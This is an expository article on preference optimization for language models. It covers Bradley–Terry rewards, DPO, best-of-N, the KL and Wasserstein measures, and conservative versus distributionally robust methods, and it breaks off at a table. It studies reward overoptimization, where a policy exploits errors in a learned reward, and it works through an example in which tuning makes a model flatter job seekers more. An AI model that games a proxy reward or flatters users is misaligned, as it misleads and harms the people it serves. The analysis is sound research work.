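# Conservatism and distributional robustness in preference optimization: which failures each prevents

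## Learning a reward from preferences and optimizing against it

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons. Someone reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and after many thousands of such choices, training shifts the model toward the kind of response people pick. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT. In current practice, according to Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first teach a model to follow instructions by showing it worked examples, then tune it on preferences, then train it further on problems whose answers a program can check. The preference stage covers qualities nobody has managed to write down as a rule, such as tone. Its effect can be large. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret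 Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite a 2022 result in which raters preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to one with 175 billion that had no comparable tuning.

Training maximizes an estimate of what people would prefer, and this objective is the weak point because the estimate comes from a finite set of choices by particular people about particular responses. Researchers have added two kinds of caution to the process, both of which start from the same few formulas. *Conservatism*, also called pessimism, means scoring a response or a model below its estimated value, and by more where the estimate is less certain. *Distributional robustness* means optimizing for the worst case over data distributions near the training distribution, so that the model still performs well when the data it meets in use differ from the data it learned from.

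### From choices to a reward

The literature treats a language model as a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to each response $y$ given a prompt $x$. The model before preference tuning is the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline, in which developers draw prompts from a collection $\mathcal D$, have the reference policy produce two responses to each, and ask a person which is better. Each record in the resulting dataset holds a prompt, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$.

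To turn choices into scores, one needs a model of how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ is $i$'s share of their combined strength, $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, the reward $r$, gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

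If two responses have equal rewards, people are equally likely to choose either one. With a gap of 1, they choose the better response about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. Lambert cautions that the formula is "not a law of nature" but an approximation that often works well. It also assumes that all the choices reflect a single reward, even though raters disagree with one another.

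The *learned reward* $\hat r$ is the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. In practice a neural network, usually a language model with an extra output that produces a single score, minimizes the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

over the dataset. This is maximum likelihood.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a cover letter, and the reference policy gives a candid reply with probability 0.9 and a flattering one with probability 0.1. Raters who see both pick the flattering reply nine times in ten. The maximum-likelihood reward gap is then $\log 9$, about 2.2, in favor of flattery.

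The estimate of 2.2 is more reliable the more often the two kinds of reply were compared. Two independent draws from the reference policy give one reply of each kind 18% of the time, so a thousand pairs contain about 180 useful comparisons. If the flattering reply had probability 0.01, there would be about 20. With 180 comparisons, switching one vote to flattery moves the estimated gap from 2.20 to 2.26. With 20, it moves the gap from 2.20 to 2.94. A real reward model is less sensitive to single votes because it generalizes from similar prompts and responses, but its score for a rare response then depends more on that similarity than on votes. Preference data are scarcest for responses the reference policy rarely produces, and optimization can shift the new policy toward those responses.

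### From a reward to a policy

The next step looks for a policy that earns a high learned reward without straying too far from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\; y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

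KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the log of the ratio of each response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. When $\beta$ is too small, true quality can fall while the learned reward keeps rising, which is called *overoptimization*.

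This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting $\hat r$ from this definition back into the objective turns the objective, prompt by prompt, into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two arguments agree, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. In words: take the reference policy, multiply each response's probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, and rescale.

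In the cover-letter example with $\beta=1$, tuning multiplies the odds of the flattering reply over the candid one by 9, so the tuned policy flatters half the time. With $\beta=0.5$, the factor is 81 and the policy flatters 90% of the time. As $\beta$ goes to zero, that share approaches 100%. The formula assumes that the policy can set its probabilities separately for each prompt. A real network shares parameters across prompts, so it only approximates the policy the formula gives.

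RLHF proper, one of three common ways to optimize for learned preferences, uses reinforcement learning. In each iteration, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to raise the scores.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), due to Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. Taking logs in the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

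$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ turns the reward-fitting loss into a loss on the policy itself:

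$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Minimizing the DPO loss needs no sampling and no reinforcement learning. DPO still learns an implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, from the same finite comparisons. The loss constrains only the margin between the two responses. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* that training can widen that margin while making the preferred response less probable, and that the lost probability must go to other responses, which may not appear in any comparison. Lambert lists Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, among the models trained with DPO or a variant, and thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one.

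*Best-of-N sampling* draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward, without changing the policy's parameters. In the example, with seven draws, the returned reply is flattering 52% of the time. Papers often plot best-of-N against $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which they treat as its KL divergence from the reference policy. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this expression is only an upper bound. If there are only two possible responses and they are equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, but the expression grows without limit as N increases. The expression is accurate when each individual response is very improbable and N is not too large, which is often roughly true for long text.

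### Four ways to measure a shift

KL is one of several measures of how far a distribution $p$ is from a distribution $q$, and the choice among them matters. Three of the four used here belong to one family, in which each measure is the average over $q$ of some function of the ratio $p/q$ that is zero when the ratio is one.

*Total variation* is the amount of probability that has to move to turn $q$ into $p$. It treats all moves alike. *KL* averages the log of the ratio under $p$, so it grows when $p$ favors things that $q$ makes rare, but only logarithmically in the ratio. *Chi-squared* averages the squared deviation of the ratio from one, and a few very large ratios can dominate it. Some texts define chi-squared without the factor of one half. The convention here keeps it, as do Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*:

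$$D_{\chi^2}(p\,\|\,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\left(\frac{p}{q}-1\right)^2\right].$$

The cover-letter example shows the difference. The tuned policy flatters half the time in both columns of the table, but the reference policy's rate of flattery differs between them.

| Measure | Formula | Flattery from 10% to 50% | Flattery from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\sum\lvert p-q\rvert$ | 0.40 | 0.49 |
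| KL | $\sum p\log(p/q)$ | 0.51 | 1.61 |
| Chi-squared | $\tfrac12\sum q\,(p/q-1)^2$ | 0.89 | 12.13 |

Total variation is nearly the same in the two cases, while KL roughly triples and chi-squared grows almost fourteenfold. The reward estimate for flattery rests on a ninth as many comparisons in the second case, so the large increase in chi-squared reflects a real difference in the data. Huang and colleagues note that KL is never more than twice chi-squared, but chi-squared can exceed any fixed multiple of KL. They also use the *coverage coefficient*, which is the average of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ under the policy $\pi$ and equals $1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Large values mean that the data provide little information about the policy. The coefficient is 2.8 in the left column and 25.3 in the right.

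*Wasserstein distance* works differently, because it needs a notion of how far apart two outcomes are. Picture $q$ as a heap of earth to be reshaped into $p$, where carrying a unit of earth from $z$ to $z'$ costs $c(z,z')$. The distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_c(p,q)=\min_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\big[c(z,z')\big],$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over the joint distributions whose two marginals are $p$ and $q$, each of which is a plan for what goes where. If every move between different outcomes costs 1, this is just total variation, and *TPO* (2026) uses that special case for groups of people that have no natural distance between them. With a finer cost, shifting probability to a lightly reworded reply is cheap and shifting it to an unrelated one is expensive.

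KL and chi-squared are infinite if $p$ gives weight to anything that has zero probability under $q$, so distributions within a finite divergence of a dataset can only reweight the records already in it. A Wasserstein ball around the dataset also includes distributions that give weight to uncollected records, provided those records resemble collected ones.

### The worst case over a set

Conservatism and distributional robustness can both take the form

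$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u\in\mathcal U}\;J(\pi,u).$$

Here $u$ is something the designer does not know exactly, $J(\pi,u)$ is how well policy $\pi$ does if $u$ is the truth, and the *uncertainty set* $\mathcal U$ contains the values of $u$ that the designer wants to guard against. The designer judges each policy by the value in $\mathcal U$ under which it does worst, and chooses the policy whose worst case is best. The set usually consists of everything within some radius of an estimate. At radius zero it contains only the estimate, and the problem is ordinary optimization. A larger radius gives more protection but worse performance if the estimate was right. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a softer version that replaces the radius with a penalty. An imagined adversary may choose any distribution of rewards that the model's beliefs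 do not rule out, but incurs a KL penalty for departing from those beliefs.

What is in the set, a reward or a distribution of data? Suppose it is a reward. The prompts stay as they were, and the score becomes suspect:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r:\;\|r-\hat r\|\le\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

Wang and colleagues describe this form, with a separate ball of radius $\delta$ around the learned rewards for each prompt, before arguing for a less cautious alternative. Suppose instead that the set holds distributions of data. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, tune the policy by solving

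$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\mathcal D':\;d(\mathcal D',\mathcal D)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D',\;y\sim\pi}\left[\hat r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Now the prompts move, and $\hat r$ keeps its full authority. (They put a similar worst case into the earlier step, where they fit $\hat r$.)

Methods' names don't reliably show whether they are conservative or distributionally robust. Wang et al. and Hahami et al. both use the term "distributionally robust optimization", but their distributions are over rewards, so their methods are conservative by the definitions used here.

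An intermediate case is *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025), which applies the worst case to the DPO loss. The unknown is the distribution of records, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and the rater's choice. (Because a loss is minimized, the max and min trade places.) A nearby distribution can contain different prompts, or the same prompts with different choices, which imply a different reward.

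In the cover-letter example, a set of rewards wide enough to include a gap of zero removes the incentive to flatter. A set of prompt distributions varies how many users ask about cover letters, so the gap stays at 2.2 however large the set is. A set of record distributions could remove the incentive or leave the gap at 2.2, depending on whether its worst-case distribution changes the votes or the questions.

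## Two failures: exploited reward errors and changed conditions of use

Users may dislike a tuned model's responses because of either of two failures, which look alike from the outside. Tuning may have steered the model toward responses that the learned reward scores too highly, and the raters who supplied the training comparisons would dislike those responses too. Or the learned reward may match those raters' preferences well, but the model is now used on different prompts or by people with different preferences.

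Let $P$ be the distribution of training prompts and $Q$ the distribution of prompts in use. Let $r_P$ be the reward that describes the training raters' preferences and $r_Q$ the one that describes the users'. *Reward error* is the average of $\hat r-r_P$ over the policy's own responses to training prompts. Optimization changes those responses, so the reward model scores text unlike its training data. Because of this *response shift*, the reward error can be small before tuning and large afterwards. By the training raters' standards, a policy's true value is its estimated value minus its reward error, so overoptimization begins when further optimization raises the reward error more than the estimated value.

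The other failure has two forms. Under *prompt shift*, $Q$ differs from $P$. Under *preference shift*, $r_Q$ differs from $r_P$, so users judge the same responses differently from the training raters. Either shift can occur without any optimization.

### Overoptimization in experiments

Measuring overoptimization takes so many judgments that collecting them from people would be too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold reward*, as a simulated rater. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-N in some runs and PPO in others. The prompts and the simulated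 rater stayed the same, so any shortfall in gold reward came from errors in the proxy.

The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$ and the reference policy's gold score set to zero, two curves fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient of the tuning objective. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The RL curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then successfully tested its predictions up to N = 60,000.

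Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The gold score of a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL as that of the smaller policy. Adding a KL penalty to RL did not improve the gold score at any given KL. The penalty acted like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

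The gold score falls, instead of just leveling off, only if the proxy's errors get worse in the direction optimization pushes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were always better, which will keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. If the proxy instead equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise that varies as much as the gold reward does, the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy score but never falls. A constant error is even less harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that it leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so best-of-N picks the same ones.

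DPO shows the same pattern, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which change the shape of the loss. They ran each method at seven strengths of KL control and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human ones. Win rates rose and then fell as KL grew, and Gao's RL formula fit them well. Runs with loose KL control often peaked after training on a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and IPO was the least prone to this decline.

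Their explanation starts from the DPO loss, which constrains only the margins between compared responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference policy, and the only data are that one rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ and another prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$. Any policy that gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability minimizes the DPO loss. One such policy gives each of them 50%, and another gives each of them 1% and the remaining 98% to $y_3$, which no rater has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so a policy can shift probability to many unjudged responses in the same way.

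Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how much additional data helps. They repeated Gao's setup with a gold reward of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N could reach with each proxy. That peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, which implies a peak about 40% higher for 500 times the data.

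They also derived a ceiling on the improvement over the reference policy:

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL, $\sigma$ the spread of true rewards across responses and $p$ the fraction of responses that suit a given prompt. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and about $2pM$ of these suit the prompt. The policy can at best pick the winner among them, and the best of many normal draws improves only as the square root of the log of their number. Responses that nobody compared contribute nothing on average. The ceiling implies that ten times as much data justifies a KL budget larger by only $\log 10$, about 2.3.

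The derivation treats each response's reward as independent of the others, so a comparison gives no information about similar responses. Real reward models do generalize to similar responses. The experiments rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ but barely distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. They also cover only best-of-N and reweighted samples from the reference policy, so they leave open how far these numbers apply to trained policies.

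Overoptimization does not occur in every training run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters for 100 steps on questions with known answers, using a judge whose stated confidence tracks how often it is right. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so it never overstated that accuracy. However, 100 steps is a short run, and questions with known answers are easier to judge than tone or tact.

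### Unfamiliar prompts and different raters

The most direct evidence on prompt shift comes from *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023), which measured it separately from response shift. The researchers tested a reward model for English summaries after translating the texts to be summarized, the summaries, or both into French, Spanish and German. The model picked the better summary in 72.3% of the original pairs, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated responses and 64.4% with both. Even random prompts lowered its accuracy less than the researchers expected, which suggests that its scores depended little on the text being summarized. The study tested only one model, and its results for a new language may not hold for a new subject.

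Reward models can lose more accuracy when the subject changes. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained separate, or *explicit*, reward models on six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When they trained on general chat, average accuracy was 75.2% on held-out chat and 62.1% on mathematics and code. When they trained on mathematics, it was 97.1% on mathematics and 50.5% elsewhere, which is about chance. The *implicit* reward models that DPO learns went from 64.6% on chat up to 72.0% on mathematics and code, so some of the differences must come from the test sets rather than from unfamiliar subjects. Implicit models did worse than explicit ones on new wording. In a controlled test, they ranked every original pair correctly but only about 2% of paraphrased pairs, while explicit models made no mistakes on either.

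A similar caution applies to *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built mostly from human prompts that had not appeared in earlier tests. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on its predecessor. But the tasks are also harder, and a model must pick one response out of four, which lowers the chance score from 50% to 25%.

The evidence on preference shift is thinner. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that annotators agreed with one another 69–77% of the time on answers to engineering and cooking questions, with three annotators and 60 items per domain. Noise alone could produce this level of agreement, even if all the annotators wanted the same things. If they share the same reward and each picks the better response 84% of the time because of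 Bradley–Terry noise, two of them will agree on about 73% of pairs. Agreement within one group also can't show whether its preferences differ from another group's. To detect preference shift, one has to show the same responses to both the training raters and the users and compare the groups' averages.

*RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models on prompts that ask for a particular style, where the model should score the matching response higher. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B did so in 70% of pairs and Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM in 63%. A learned reward can therefore have a bias toward certain styles that even an explicit request only partly overrides. When users don't state their preferences, the reward model has even less information about what they want.

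Gao and colleagues describe a related problem that their experiment could not capture. Raters sometimes choose responses that only appear to match their intent, so a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly can still fail to reflect what they want.

### An identity with three losses

The true value in use is the average of the users' reward over prompts in use. Write $\mathbb E_P$ and $\mathbb E_Q$ for averages over training prompts and prompts in use, with responses drawn from the policy $\pi$ in both cases. Starting from $\mathbb E_Q[r_Q]$, add and subtract $\mathbb E_Q[r_P]$, $\mathbb E_P[r_P]$ and $\mathbb E_P[\hat r]$, and group the results:

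$$\underbrace{\mathbb E_Q[r_Q]}_{\text{true value in use}}=\underbrace{\mathbb E_P[\hat r]}_{\text{estimated value}}-\underbrace{\mathbb E_P[\hat r-r_P]}_{\text{reward error}}-\underbrace{\big(\mathbb E_P[r_P]-\mathbb E_Q[r_P]\big)}_{\text{prompt shift}}-\underbrace{\mathbb E_Q[r_P-r_Q]}_{\text{preference shift}}.$$

This is exact for every policy. Any of the subtracted terms can be negative, in which case the change helps.

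The rewards need a common scale. Comparisons determine $\hat r$ only up to a constant for each prompt, so we can choose the constants to make $\hat r$ and $r_P$ agree on average over the reference policy's responses to that prompt. The untuned model then has zero reward error, and any later reward error comes from tuning. Comparing $r_P$ with $r_Q$, or rewards across prompts, requires more absolute information than comparisons provide, such as ratings on a fixed scale.

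Papers divide the total error differently. Wang and colleagues use the same prompt distribution for training and deployment, so prompt shift is zero, and they measure the learned reward against the average preference of the user population. Their gap therefore combines reward error and preference shift. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) also splits the total error into three parts, including one due to a shift in reward. Another is sampling error from using finitely many prompts and responses, which the identity above leaves out because it uses exact averages.

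The cover-letter example can show all three losses. Suppose half the training prompts ask about a cover letter and half ask for code. The tuned and untuned policies give equally good answers to the coding prompts, worth 2 to everyone. A candid reply about a cover letter is worth 0 to everyone. A flattering one is really worth 1.2 to the training raters, but chance variation in their votes put the learned gap between the two replies at 2.2. The developer then deploys the model on a site for job seekers, where every prompt concerns a cover letter and flattery is worth −1 because it loses people interviews.

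| | Untuned (flatters 10%) | Tuned, KL coefficient 1 (50%) | Tuned, KL coefficient 0.5 (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated value | 1.06 | 1.50 | 1.94 |
| Reward error | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Prompt shift | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Preference shift | 0.22 | 1.10 | 1.98 |
| True value in use | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.90 |

The estimated value rises with each round of tuning, while the true value falls. Most of the damage from tuning comes from preference shift. Knowing the training raters' reward perfectly would have eliminated the reward error, but the model would still have flattered the job seekers.

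### Telling the losses apart

The loss from reward error generally grows with optimization pressure, since optimization selects for responses that $\hat r$ overrates. The loss from prompt shift can grow or shrink. In the table it shrinks, because tuning improves the cover-letter replies by the training raters' standards. The loss from preference shift grows whenever tuning amplifies something the two groups value differently. So harder prompts alone can't explain a loss that grows with pressure, but either reward error or preference shift could. The original raters can distinguish the two by judging the tuned model on the original prompts. If they also see a decline, the model is overoptimized.

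If a model has the same failure before preference tuning, reward error is not the cause. Karouzos and colleagues tested two base models, before any preference tuning, on summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. An automated judge preferred Llama-3.1-8B's summary to the human-written one 45.0% of the time on Reddit posts and 16.0% on news. For OLMo-3-7B, the figures were 41.8% and 39.1%. A developer who tuned Llama on Reddit preferences and then saw poor news summaries might blame the learned reward, although a 29-point gap existed before tuning. The same change of prompts barely affected OLMo, so the effect of a shift depends on the model as well as the prompts.

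More labels from the same raters on the same prompts slowly reduce reward error, but they don't reduce any difference between $P$ and $Q$ or between $r_P$ and $r_Q$.

Extra labels may not fix reward error if the reward model is too simple to represent $r_P$ exactly, because the best fit to the reference policy's responses may not be the best fit to the tuned policy's. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that even unlimited labels on the old responses may then fail to produce the best policy. The extra labels should therefore cover the current policy's responses. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of doing this repeatedly. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and retrains the reward model on fresh labels at each stage, their RL formula gains a term $\beta d\log k$. This extrapolation assumes that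 $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same across stages, and they did not run the experiment.

Prompt shift calls for data from the new domain. Karouzos and colleagues raised Llama's win rate on news to 83.4% by fine-tuning it on news summaries written by a larger model. Some of that gain may come from the larger model's better writing as well as the familiar subject, and training on such synthetic data made the outputs much less varied. The labels have to come from the users when the shift is in preferences.

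### When the reward model errs because the prompt is new

The identity evaluates $\hat r$ only on training prompts. But a reward model can be accurate there and wrong on a new kind of prompt, and it isn't obvious which term should carry the blame. Splitting the prompt-shift term makes this clearer:

$$\mathbb E_P[r_P]-\mathbb E_Q[r_P]=\underbrace{\big(\mathbb E_P[\hat r]-\mathbb E_Q[\hat r]\big)}_{\text{visible loss}}+\underbrace{\big(\mathbb E_Q[\hat r-r_P]-\mathbb E_P[\hat r-r_P]\big)}_{\text{hidden loss}}.$$

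The visible loss is the drop in the learned reward, which a developer can compute without new labels by running the reward model on the new prompts. The hidden loss is the additional reward error on those prompts. One could equally count it under reward error by changing the prompts before correcting the reward, since the order does not affect the sum of the two terms. Either way, the developer cannot detect the hidden loss from the learned reward.

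Suppose a reward model has learned from votes on cover letters that people like reassurance, and now scores answers to someone with chest pain. If $\hat r$ and $r_P$ agree on average over the untuned model's answers to such questions, the hidden loss is zero before tuning and grows as the policy becomes more reassuring. More votes on cover letters won't fix this, but votes from the same raters on medical questions could. The loss grows with optimization, as it does with a reward error, but fixing it requires data on new prompts, as it does with prompt shift.

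*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports this combination in training runs whose reward came from scoring responses against written criteria. On medical prompts unlike those used in training, the gold score rose to 31.2% by about step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. In a parallel experiment on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Because the model improved on the unfamiliar prompts before further optimization undid part of the gain, the prompts' difficulty alone cannot explain the decline.

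Accuracy tests can miss this. In the translation experiment by LeVine and colleagues, unfamiliar prompts lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, unfamiliar responses by 6.6, and both together by 7.9. The combined drop is slightly less than the sum, so there is no sign that the two problems make each other worse. But the test used a fixed set of responses, while training pushes a policy toward whatever the reward model overrates. Malik and colleagues likewise found that a high benchmark score does not guarantee good RLHF results, which can be much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different model families.

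The hidden loss also limits what either kind of caution can do alone. Optimizing for the worst case over prompt distributions can guard only against the visible loss if responses are still scored with $\hat r$, as in the policy-tuning objective of Mandal and colleagues. A conservative penalty can guard against the hidden loss, but only if the developer applies it to the new prompts and its measure of uncertainty rises on them.

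## Conservatism through confidence sets and reward ensembles

An optimizer that picks the response with the highest estimated reward tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Suppose a hundred responses are all worth 0, and the error in each estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the hundred is about 2.5 on average.

Uneven uncertainty makes this worse because the highest estimate usually comes from the noisiest group. Suppose ten common responses each have a true reward of 1, with estimation errors of about 0.1, and a thousand rare responses have a true reward of 0, with errors of about 1. The highest estimate is about 1.15 among the common responses and about 3.2 among the rare ones, so the optimizer picks a rare response with a true reward of 0.

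### Lower confidence bounds

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset and cannot try new actions to see their results. Preference optimization on a fixed set of comparisons has the same limitation. Offline reinforcement learning methods often address it by ranking options by a *lower confidence bound*, $\hat r(y)-b(y)$, where $\hat r(y)$ is the estimated reward and the margin $b(y)$ is wide enough that the true reward very probably lies within $b(y)$ of the estimate.

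In the example, subtracting margins of three standard deviations lowers the score of the best common response to about 0.85 and that of the best rare one to about 0.2, so the optimizer usually picks a common response. The margins have to hold for all the responses at once. Margins of two standard deviations would leave the rare response with the higher score, 1.2 compared with 0.95, because some of a thousand estimates will be off by more than two standard deviations.

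A short argument shows what the subtraction achieves. Let $y^*$ be the best response and $\hat y$ the one with the highest lower bound. If all the margins hold, then

$$r(\hat y)\;\ge\;\hat r(\hat y)-b(\hat y)\;\ge\;\hat r(y^*)-b(y^*)\;\ge\;r(y^*)-2b(y^*).$$

The outer steps use the margins, and the middle one uses the fact that $\hat y$ has the highest lower bound. The loss is therefore at most twice the margin of the *best* response. If the optimizer ranks responses by $\hat r$ alone, the same reasoning bounds the loss by $b(y^*)+b(\hat y)$, which includes the margin of the selected response and can be very large. Good data on one good response is therefore enough for the pessimistic rule, whereas ranking by $\hat r$ requires good data on every response that might look good. However, the pessimistic rule will probably rank an excellent but rare response below a familiar one.

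### More data, same failure

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, applied this idea to rewards learned from comparisons. They assume that the reward is linear, $r(x,y)=\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$. Here $\phi$ is a known list of $d$ features, such as the activations just before a language model's final layer, and $\theta$ is an unknown list of weights. From $n$ comparisons they compute the maximum-likelihood weights $\hat\theta$ and the matrix

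$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\phi(x_i,y_i)-\phi(x_i,y_i')\big)\big(\phi(x_i,y_i)-\phi(x_i,y_i')\big)^{\top},$$

which records the directions in which the compared responses differed. Their confidence set is an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$, narrow in directions that the comparisons tested often and wide in the others. A policy's pessimistic value is its lowest value over this set. If $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average of the features over the policy's responses, that value is

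$$\hat J(\pi)=(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\cdot\hat\theta\;-\;f\sqrt{(\bar\phi_\pi-v)^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)}.$$

The factor $f$ shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The reference vector $v$ sets the reward's zero point, which comparisons do not determine.

They then construct a case with a single prompt and four responses in which the plain estimate fails. The true weights are $(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$.

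| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | $n-1$ with B |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | $n-1$ with A, one with C |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0.0 | one with B |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

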